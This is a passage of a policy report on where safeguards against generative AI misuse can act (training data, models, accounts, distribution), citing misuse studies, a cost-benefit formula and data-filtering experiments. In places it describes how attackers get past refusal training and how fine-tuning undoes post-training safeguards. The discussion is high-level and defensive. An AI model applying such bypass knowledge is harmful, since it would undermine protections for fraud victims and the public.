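# Where safeguards against generative AI misuse sit: training data, models, accounts and distribution

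## The four places where a safeguard can act

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in existing data. Its core is a model, which a developer makes by running a learning procedure over a large body of examples, the training data. This procedure produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights. A user submits a request, called a prompt, and the model returns an output. Chatbots, image generators and tools that read a script aloud in a particular person's voice all work this way.

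Misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. It excludes errors, such as a chatbot inventing a drug dose for someone who asked in good faith. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and two sister organisations, makes the same distinction between deliberate use and malfunction, but it also counts attacks on the AI systems themselves, such as the theft of training data. A safeguard is any measure that aims to prevent misuse, limit its harm or help trace it.

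Which safeguards can work depends largely on who holds the model's weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another), so every request passes through the provider. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that restricting what a model will do for a given user may be workable only under this arrangement, where the user never gets full access to the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and once the provider has released them, it no longer sees the requests.

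### What misuse looks like in practice

Marchal and colleagues made the most detailed count of misuse cases from the early years of generative AI. They gathered 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using keyword searches and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. Two researchers independently read each report and noted the tactic and, where the report allowed it, the goal. In nearly nine out of ten cases, the misuser relied on the system's ordinary capabilities. Almost all attacks on the systems themselves were demonstrations by researchers. The only two real-world attacks the team found were a tool to stop the scraping of copyrighted art and a chatbot that would answer anything.

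Impersonation was the most common tactic. Of the 56 times the team linked it to a medium, 28 were audio and 21 video. The most common goals were swaying public opinion (27%), making money from products and services (21%), and scams and fraud (18%). Impersonation made up 22 of the 45 tactics recorded in scams. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) describes a reported case from February 2024 in which an employee of an international company transferred HK$200 million after a video meeting where everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was a synthetic imposter.

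These figures cover only cases that reached the press. The researchers acknowledge that newspapers favour sensational cases and that companies keep others private. The study also made no comparison with older methods such as photo editing, which Marchal and Xu thought were still more prevalent. Some of the troubling uses did not clearly break the tools' terms of service, which matters for where safeguards go because a filter that looks for forbidden requests would catch few of them. For example, campaign staff published flattering synthetic images of their own candidate without disclosing how they had made them.

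*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on five one-day workshops with 43 experts from 15 countries. Trust and safety is the industry's name for the work of keeping harmful content and conduct off online services. The workshops covered child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism, with one on each topic. They began in March 2024, when the DeepMind count ends, and finished in January 2025, so the testimony is older than the publication date suggests.

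Generative AI mainly adds scale. A romance scammer who once wrote to a handful of people can now oversee chatbots that write to many more. Participants also described a growing number of attackers, because the tools require so little skill, and a growing number of targets, because one photo or video online is enough to start from. A child-safety expert said workloads sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources did not grow. Experts in different fields disagreed about how much had changed. Anti-scam experts expected defenders to benefit from the same tools and the present uneasy balance to hold. Election experts thought the information environment was already so poor that generative AI might make only a modest difference.

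Several participants said that attackers were moving to openly available models as commercial chatbots' safeguards became stricter. These accounts call for some caution because each field had only one group of eight to ten people, and Google, the host, sells access to hosted models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reaches the compatible view that malicious actors can bypass the usual protections when a model is open-weight.

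### One fraud at each of the four layers

A safeguard can act at four layers, where people collect the training data, build and run the model, open an account for the user, and distribute the output to its audience. A hypothetical case shows how their positions differ. Suppose a fraudster takes a recording of a head teacher from a school's website, clones the voice with an AI tool, and sends several hundred parents a voice message asking them to pay for a school trip into a new bank account.

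**Training data.** The people who assemble the recordings, texts or images from which a model will learn control this stage. They may work for the model's developer or be outsiders who publish a dataset for anyone to use. The difference can matter. A 2023 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators. Whoever assembles the data can inspect it and leave things out. *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview by the non-profit research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI removed sexual and violent material before training its image generator DALL-E 3. However, the overview notes that filtering can only happen before training.

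Filtering the training data is close to useless against the school-trip fraud. A voice model learns from ordinary speech, which contains nothing harmful to remove. The data need not include the head teacher's voice either, since the fraudster supplies it later. The people who assemble the data also can't know what users will later ask for. Filtering makes more sense where the ability itself is the problem, as with image generators that are trained on pictures of nudity and can then produce fake intimate images of real people.

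**Model.** Developers can use refusal training to teach a model to decline prohibited requests. If they host the model, they can also check prompts and outputs with a classifier, which is a separate program. They can have the system add a watermark, a signal in the audio that a detector can find later.

A hosting provider sees the voice sample, the script and the finished message, so it could block a script that reads like a known scam. But a real school might also ask parents to pay for a trip, and some people clone voices with the owner's consent. Marchal and colleagues found politicians who had simulated their own voices to address constituents in other languages. The provider does not know whether the head teacher agreed to the cloning, and it never sees the parents who receive the message.

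**Account.** Whoever gives users access controls the safeguards here. This is often the model's provider, but it may be a company that has built an app on someone else's model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that classifiers and user monitoring may be relevant to these companies too. The operator of such an app knows its customers, but the model's provider may know only the app.

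A service operator can connect requests from one account that look harmless individually. A day-old account that produces three hundred versions of one payment request, each with a different parent's name, is suspicious whatever the wording. The operator can cap the number of requests, ask for identification or close the account. But this pattern doesn't appear if a fraudster makes one message and copies it, and the operator doesn't know where the file goes once it leaves the service.

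Tying accounts to real people may deter some misusers. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India about AI in political communication. Indian fact-checkers told them that use of ElevenLabs, a voice-generation service, for voice cloning fell away once the company introduced a fee. The fee was about a dollar a month, too little to price anyone out, and the researchers attributed the drop to the link with an identifiable payment account. The fact-checkers did not have the company's usage data, and their observations don't show how many of the missing users had switched to another tool.

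**Distribution.** Phone networks, messaging services, email providers and social media platforms control the last layer. They can see the sender, the number of recipients and any complaints. In the school-trip case, the messaging service is the first operator that can notice a new number contacting hundreds of people who have never heard from it. The service can slow the sender down, suspend the number or warn the recipients.

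The messaging service has no access to the prompt or to information about which tool, if any, made the audio. If the service is end-to-end encrypted, it cannot access the audio either. One established method matches files against a list of digital fingerprints of known harmful material, so it only works on files that have been identified before. The child-safety experts in Kelley and colleagues' workshops feared that endless new synthetic images would defeat this method, and a new recording for every parent would cause the same problem. Distribution still costs misusers money, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, getting content in front of people is often more expensive than generating it.

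After that, the parents are the only remaining check, and a weak one. In one study the same report cites, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

### The measures by layer

The table lists the main measures. Most of the weaknesses in the last column come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but those for identity checks and limits on mass sending come from Daepp and colleagues.

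| Layer | Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering | Removes harmful material before training | Sorting errors; hard to do well on very large datasets |
| Model | Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline requests its developer has ruled out | Attackers keep finding new ways past it |
| Model | Unlearning | Suppresses a harmful ability the model already has | Often fragile; can affect other abilities |
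| Model | Classifiers | Check prompts and outputs against the rules | Cost extra computing power; vulnerable to some attacks |
| Model | Watermark | Places a detectable signal in the content | Some alterations remove it; others can forge it |
| Account | Identity check | Ties an account to a real person or organisation | The records could serve to suppress speech |
| Account | Rate limit | Caps the requests from one account in a given time | One message copied many times counts once |
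| Account | Monitoring and bans | Finds suspicious patterns and closes accounts | Some misuse is hard to spot; can hinder useful safety research |
| Distribution | Group-size limits and bot detection | Slow down mass sending | Political campaigns can hire influencers or pay content farms |
| Distribution | Detection of AI content | Flags probable AI output, which a platform can then label | Unreliable; accuracy differs between media |
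| Model to distribution | Provenance metadata | Attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited | Some alterations strip it out |

Provenance metadata has its own row because it works only if the software that makes the file writes the record and the platform that shows the file keeps and reads it.

### Other ways to divide the field

There is no standard list of layers. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, uses three levels. It counts data filtering and later training as model-level measures, monitoring and access control as deployment-level measures, and testing models before release as governance. This grouping suits a paper about what leading developers do about weapons and cyberattacks, because those developers usually control both their data and their models. Daepp and colleagues, who write about propaganda, divide their recommendations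 between model, platform and audience. They put identity checks on users at the model level, along with watermarks.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses a division closer to the one here: model construction, model access, content dissemination and belief formation. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), a survey of specialists, sorts measures by whether they act on the content, the person who receives it, its producer or its distribution.

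This report divides the four layers by who controls them. Training data is separate from the model because the two can be in different hands, and because the data has to be filtered before the model learns from it. Accounts are separate because the operator of an app may know its customers while the company behind the model does not. This division leaves out others who can also stop a fraud, such as the parent who rings the school and the bank that holds up the transfer. The school-trip fraudster relies on banks, phone companies, platforms and police not sharing what they know, and the anti-scam experts in Kelley and colleagues' workshops wanted them to share far more of it.

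## Reasons for placing a safeguard early or late

A bank that holds the school-trip payments acts later than an AI provider that blocks the script, and its staff have more evidence: a new account, a run of identical payments, and perhaps a complaint from a parent. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell sort safeguards by when they act. They describe misuse as a sequence, the Misuse Chain, in which an actor gains the capabilities needed for the misuse, the misuse causes harm, and society responds.

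Filtering training data, refusal training and most limits on accounts restrict the capabilities available for misuse. A platform that slows the spread of a fake video mitigates the harm, and a court that convicts the video's maker responds to it. Misuse can also require capabilities that don't involve AI. Someone with a list of AI-designed toxins still has to buy chemicals, and a propagandist with a language model still needs social media accounts that look real. A chemical supplier or a social media platform can therefore also act early in the chain, by refusing an order or asking a new user for identification.

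### Weighing misuse against legitimate use

Almost every measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. These measures can also harm or benefit people who aren't directly involved. If a developer denies academics access to a model, outsiders learn less about its faults. But researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that internet users would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it.

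To judge whether a measure is worth having, the two researchers multiply two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product is the harm the measure prevents divided by the benefit it destroys, so a score above 1 means the measure does more good than harm. In its prose, the paper inverts the Targetedness Ratio, defining it as the percentage loss of use divided by the percentage loss of misuse. The calculations below follow the paper's equation, because only the equation gives a better-targeted measure a higher score.

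Suppose people make 1,000,000 legitimate uses of an image generator, worth $1 each, and 1,000 misuses, which cost their victims $500 each. The legitimate uses are worth $1,000,000 and the misuses cost $500,000, so the Value Ratio is 0.5. Suppose also that blocking a use destroys all its value and blocking a misuse prevents all its harm. A filter that stops 80% of the misuses and 1% of the legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 80 and a score of 40. It prevents $400,000 of harm and costs legitimate users $10,000. A cruder filter that stops 30% of the misuses and 20% of the legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 1.5. Its score is 0.75 because it prevents $150,000 of harm and destroys $200,000 of value, so people would be better off without it.

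Even the good filter blocks far more legitimate requests (10,000) than misuses (800), but it is worth having because each misuse does so much damage. The score doesn't measure scale, so a filter that stopped 0.8% of misuses and 0.01% of legitimate requests would also score 40 but prevent only $4,000 of harm. The formula leaves out the cost of building the filter and any loss of privacy.

The larger difficulty is that hardly anyone has real figures to put into the formula. Anderljung and Hazell left such estimates to future research. Three years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found limited evidence of how well safeguards work across real-world uses, partly because developers differ so much in what they disclose. For now, the formula helps more with identifying what an argument about placement depends on than with settling the argument.

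### Why later measures tend to be better targeted

An early safeguard has to work with little information. A developer who trains a model to refuse certain questions must choose which ones before anyone has asked them. "What are the most effective ways to hack this network?" could come from a criminal or from a security consultant hired by the network's owner. A platform or police officer acting later can see what the person made and how they used it.

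In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a rule against any output about violence. It would stop some harmful text, but it would also stop a student from analysing a violent novel. They therefore advise developers and policymakers to prefer later measures where possible. Criminal law mostly works this way too, since the police spend more effort on finding and punishing offenders than on keeping useful tools from everybody. Exceptions include drones with built-in limits on where they can fly.

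The two researchers give three conditions that favour acting early. They don't all have to hold at once.

One reason to place a safeguard early is that later measures don't work well enough. In 2021, two researchers had a drug-discovery model look for toxic molecules. It listed more than 40,000 within hours on a 2015 laptop, including some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Nobody can guard every place where an attacker might release a poison, and punishment comes too late for the victims. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, therefore recommends offering such models only through an API, with a filter for the most toxic results and an approval process for scientists who work on countermeasures. A determined group could still train its own model, but fewer people would be able to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell expect controls on the chemicals and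 on companies that synthesise them to matter even more.

Another condition is that the harm is very large, which can justify even a blunt measure. Withdrawing a system stops every use and every misuse, so the Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the score equals the Value Ratio. Withdrawal therefore passes the test if the misuses do more harm than the uses do good. The paper's example of a capability that would be better not to exist is DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in photographs. The legitimate uses of drug-discovery models, however, may well be worth more than the expected harm. For these models, the size of the possible harm is a reason to put more effort into designing a precise restriction.

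The remaining condition is that the measure barely affects legitimate use. Some early measures meet it because they block nobody and only make the output traceable, so that someone else can act later. A provider can add a watermark, or keep a record of everything its model writes and compare it with text found online. Researchers have also shown how to give each copy of an image model its own fingerprint, which appears in every picture from that copy and can lead back to the user who had it. Platforms can then label the pictures, and police with a warrant can look for the person who made them. In the school-trip case, a record at the voice service would not have stopped the message, but after the first complaint it could have shown which account made the recording. Such records also create privacy risks and can produce false matches.

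An early restriction can also give defenders time. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes how the AI company Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies access to a model before releasing it more widely. These organisations used the time to find exposed computer systems and strengthen them against attacks the model could enable. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success because it depended on one company's choice, and no lasting arrangement would make the next company do the same.

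Early restrictions also weaken over time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point to the falling cost of training a model. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers will always release models without safeguards, and the more developers there are, the harder it is for a government to oversee them all. A year earlier, Hazell and the paper's senior author, Anderljung, had argued that growing harms would make early restrictions increasingly necessary. Both claims can be true, so early restrictions may become harder to enforce as they become more necessary.

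Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more work on the later stages, which they divide into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. Their example is spear phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message tailored to one recipient. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, teach them to recognise suspicious messages, and leave false documents on its servers so that a thief can't tell which ones are real. None of these steps depends on which model the attacker used, or on whether they used one.

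### Who has to cooperate

A measure can score well on the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and still fail because nobody is in a position to carry it out. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, by Goldstein, Sastry and others, addresses this problem. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive attempt to change what an audience thinks. To run one with a language model, a propagandist needs a model that writes convincing text, reliable access to it, a way to spread the text, and people who will believe it. Defenders can intervene at each of these points, so the paper sorts measures into four stages, from model construction to belief formation.

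The researchers assess every measure by four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build it, leaving politics aside. Social feasibility covers law, institutions and incentives, including whether one organisation could act alone. Downside risk is the harm the measure itself might do, for example through censorship or bias. Impact is how much it would reduce the threat if it worked. Removing all AI-written text from the internet would have an enormous impact, but nobody could do it. Warning people about such text is easy but achieves much less.

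The table condenses five of the assessments, which date from January 2023.

| Stage and measure | Technical feasibility | Social feasibility | Downside risk | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction: governments restrict the collection of training data | Laws are possible, but blocking access to internet text is hard | Strict versions need strong political will | Hurts legitimate industries and research on detection | Limited unless the rules bind every developer |
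| Access: AI providers restrict how people use their models | Some already do | Needs coordination; each provider has a reason to defect | Concentrates power in a few companies | Useful if no comparable open model exists |
| Dissemination: platforms and AI providers identify AI content together | Feasible for public posts, perhaps not for encrypted channels | Needs many separate partnerships | May flag the wrong accounts | Depends on how many take part |
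| Dissemination: platforms require proof that a user is human | Several forms exist | A platform can act alone | Threatens anonymity | Basic tests are easy to get past; newer ones may raise costs |
| Belief: institutions teach media literacy | Needs no new technology | Many organisations can act alone | May reduce trust in genuine content | Helps against propaganda from any source |

Measures at the construction stage generally have low social feasibility because nearly every developer would have to adopt them. Controls on AI hardware are an exception. Only a few companies make the machines that produce advanced chips, so a government can restrict exports of those machines without worldwide agreement. Limits on access face a collective action problem. Every provider might prefer that all of them vet customers carefully, but each can win business by vetting less, and propagandists will go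 to whichever provider does.

These are the researchers' judgements, informed by a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021. They concern text only, and the team did not rank the measures. Even so, the criteria add a point that the Misuse-Use Tradeoff leaves out: a late measure that a single platform can introduce may be better than an early one that looks more powerful but needs competitors' consent.

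### The context that a model lacks

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in favour of late safeguards, arguing in *AI safety is not a model property* that the harm from a misuse usually depends on facts the model doesn't have.

The essay's first example is phishing. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment, as thousands of honest emails do. The attachment causes the harm, and the attacker doesn't need to show it to the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Biological weapons raise a similar difficulty, because most of the questions an attacker would need to ask are about ordinary bioengineering. Propagandists don't need false statements. The essay cites research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had about 50 times the effect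 of false content. A model that never wrote a falsehood could still summarise real news stories for someone who then presented them misleadingly.

This problem differs from users getting around a model's refusals. Developers may be able to fix a refusal that fails, but a model that writes a polite email about a deadline has followed its rules, so there is nothing to fix.

This argument weakens the case for relying on the model, but much less the case for acting at the account. Narayanan and Kapoor think reviewing an account afterwards is far easier than judging each request as it arrives, because a reviewer can see the pattern across requests and may have an actual attack as evidence of what the user intended. They also acknowledged that little reliable evidence existed on how well such monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it. Against phishing, they favour email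 scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. Their essay originally listed sexual images of adults made without their consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person has consented. It can refuse reliably only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the text but said that many developers reasonably refuse all intimate images, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. In the terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, both refusals are poorly targeted, but they differ in Value Ratio.

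*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. Kapoor is a co-author, though, and the paper came out of a meeting on the benefits of open AI. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a direct reply to the original essay, Cullen O'Keefe thinks that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful. The original essay allows exceptions, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

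Another answer is to supply the missing context about the user. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts with the example that a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous might both ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Wybitul proposes that a provider sort outputs into risk categories and give the riskier ones only to users with the right credentials. An identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, might be enough for moderate-risk material, while high-risk material would require a biosafety certificate.

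Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of requests. The burden would be small for such a broad rule, since verified users would still get their answers. But the scheme is a proposal, and no one has tested whether software can reliably sort outputs into these categories. It would also link people's names to their questions and could shut out scientists in countries that don't issue the certificates.

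### Harms that are hard to stop later

Some harms are mostly done before a later safeguard can act. A platform can limit the spread of a sexual image of a child, but the image has already been made. Biological weapons don't spread through online platforms, so a safeguard there cannot stop their distribution. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) separates safeguards that AI developers can build from "societal safeguards", which typically involve controls in the physical world. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check what its customers have requested before shipping it.

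A single safeguard failure could do unusually great harm if it helped someone start a pandemic. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* notes that pandemic deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that a few extreme events account for much of the expected toll. A fraud filter that misses one fraudulent message in five can still be well worth having, but the same error rate in the last defence against a pandemic would be a reason to add earlier safeguards.

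Kapoor and Narayanan address such cases in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), replying that a biological attack depends on many steps after the AI has given its advice. The attacker must obtain materials, access special equipment and apply practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can act on those steps now by improving the screening of DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would offer protection whether or not the attacker had used AI. They argue that restricting models depends on a single chokepoint and gains a few months at most, because openly available models follow the leading ones so closely. They accept that restrictions might help in the short run, especially while schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended against cyberattacks. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the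 wrong approach to AI misuse*, likewise argues that a serious attempt to lock down dangerous capabilities would be ineffective and damage freedom.

The evidence on how much protection the physical steps provide is mixed. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* (2026), a forum post, cites a laboratory trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, AI showed signs of helping with particular tasks but had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks. The post also reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the 100th percentile among experts who had taken a virology test. The trial is closer than the test to what an attacker would have to do, but its result applies only to the models and tasks it used, and models have been improving quickly.

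The post favours physical controls first, provided that the dangerous process needs inputs others can see and takes long enough for someone to intervene. Ordering DNA and growing a pathogen may meet both conditions. If a future weapon were cheap, quick and easy to make unnoticed, waiting for a later layer would fail. Releasing a model's weights raises the same concern sooner. A provider that discovers misuse can cut off API access that day, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The post therefore suggests that releases that are harder to reverse should face a higher bar, and that a developer should have to show more before publishing weights than before opening an API.

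## Training data filtering and governance

The main reason to place a safeguard in the training data is that if a model never learns a dangerous ability, nobody has to guard against its use at every request. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers no longer see the requests. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, contrast filtering with refusal training, which leaves the unwanted ability in the model, so users can still find ways to elicit it.

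### How developers filter a dataset

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole procedure, from the choice of material to the final tests. The researchers worked at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group that builds open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted to know whether a language model would stay ignorant of biological threats if its training data left the subject out.

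A developer must first define the unwanted material. The team used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Experts wrote the test's questions, which cover virology and laboratory techniques that have both peaceful and hostile uses. One asks which virus-based carriers can deliver genes to both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is ordinary knowledge in gene therapy.

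Next, the developer has to find this material among hundreds of millions of documents. The team had a language model list key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then used a simple program to search the training data for them. Nearly 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. Because words such as "pathogen" also appear in many harmless texts, the team scored the rest with a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, including general biology that the team wanted to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for model training.

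The developer then removes whatever scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous text but also discards more harmless text. The team's strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the listed terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used the classifier in a smaller final stage, where it reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. All the models learned from the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

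The team tested the finished models, which had 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), on the removed subject and on other abilities. Multiple-choice questions can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, filtering helped, but less than the best safeguards that developers add after training. Scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent loss.

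### How well the ignorance lasts

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, as anyone with the weights could do. They trained the models on about 300 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. This took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. Safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted for all 10,000.

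Filtering also held up better when the new training was unrelated to biology. Training on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a high barrier, because someone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Finding good text to train on may be harder, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. A dangerous collection might require rarer expertise, although the team didn't know how much effort a successful one would take. Filtering is therefore likely to hinder an amateur more than a well-funded laboratory.

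The experiment was also limited to text-only models that had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. Its multiple-choice test measured knowledge of facts but not the planning and practical skill that building a weapon also takes. Removing so much text may have had effects that standard tests miss, and other attacks might have worked better than the ones the team tried.

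Filtering seems to suit some kinds of misuse better than others. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise scientific facts because models learn them from a small subset of documents, which a developer can remove, while rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge.

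The team also tried to misinform the models, not just withhold knowledge from them, by adding documents with false biology to the training data. This failed, and some models' scores on the biology tests rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better.

### Removing single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard each one in full. One article in Rathi and Radford's data is about growing vegetables without soil and mentions *E. coli* in a single sentence. Discarding the article would lose the farming text, while keeping it would let the medical fragment through. A model can learn from many such fragments. Radford's earlier work on the language model GPT-2 found that it had learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

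Rathi and Radford filtered training data token by token. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A small classifier labeled each token using the words on both sides, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. The researchers compared two ways of handling the flagged tokens. In one, the model received the tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced the tokens with a blank placeholder.

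The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. When placeholders replaced the filtered text, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had the same effect as cutting computing power to about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They did slightly worse in biology but not in other subjects.

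The factor of 7,000 measures how much the model failed to learn, but it is a poor measure of how hard the knowledge is to restore. To test that, the researchers retrained the models on medical papers. A model with placeholders needed 13 times as much text to catch up as one that had gone through unlearning, which tries to suppress an ability after training. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned one.

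Token filtering also made refusal training work better. After the researchers trained the models to decline medical questions, the models with placeholders declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for different branches of medicine.

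This filtering method depends heavily on the classifier. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more text, but then the model gets worse at everything. The labels also came from models far more capable than the ones being trained, and a company building the most capable model yet would not have a stronger model to supply them.

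### Hacking skills and general coding

Medicine has its own vocabulary, whereas much of what a hacker needs to know is also useful to an ordinary programmer. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without these cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

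*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as training went on, and traced the improvement to security content in its general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The test then gave the model three attempts to build a working attack on each of a set of recently disclosed flaws, some in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

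The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so most of that improvement must have come from somewhere else. General coding practice is a likely source. A programmer fixing a fault reads unfamiliar code, works out where it breaks and tests that explanation, and an attacker does much the same. A developer could remove those skills only by making the model worse at programming, which is one of its main selling points.

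Timing may also explain part of the result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 had already learned. The models in *Deep Ignorance* never saw the filtered documents. K3 is also about 400 times their size. Moonshot's result therefore shows that a late cut removed little from a very large model, but not what filtering from the beginning would have done.

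Kimi K3.1 Pro still had considerable cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. On three new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest range.

According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability with an open release, not to remove the capability entirely. It argued that open models also help defenders, such as teams checking old code for flaws. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it. The cuts met Moonshot's goal by that measure, but an attacker still gets far more help from K3.1 Pro than from K3.

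### Images of children

Image generators can combine what they learned from different pictures to produce things that appear nowhere in their training data. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the child-protection organisation Thorn wrote with AI companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face, therefore asks developers to do more than remove illegal images.

Thorn advises developers to avoid sources with a known risk of containing child sexual abuse material, search their datasets for it, remove it and report confirmed cases to the authorities. Reporting matters because an image may be evidence of a crime against a real child. Companies that host datasets can also search them before publication, which protects every developer who would otherwise have downloaded the material.

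A model trained only on lawful images can learn what children look like from family photographs and what sexual content looks like from pictures of adults, and it may then be able to combine the two. Thorn therefore tells developers to address the risk of having both kinds of material in the same training data, for video and audio as well as images. The simplest way is to leave one of them out. A general-purpose image generator trained without pornography can still illustrate a children's book or an advertisement for school shoes. It would be less useful to makers of lawful adult material, but most other users would hardly notice.

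Keeping the two apart protects only the models whose developers do it. Thorn reports that offenders mainly use openly shared models whose developers barely checked the training data, and that they train these models further on existing abuse images.

### Records and restricted data

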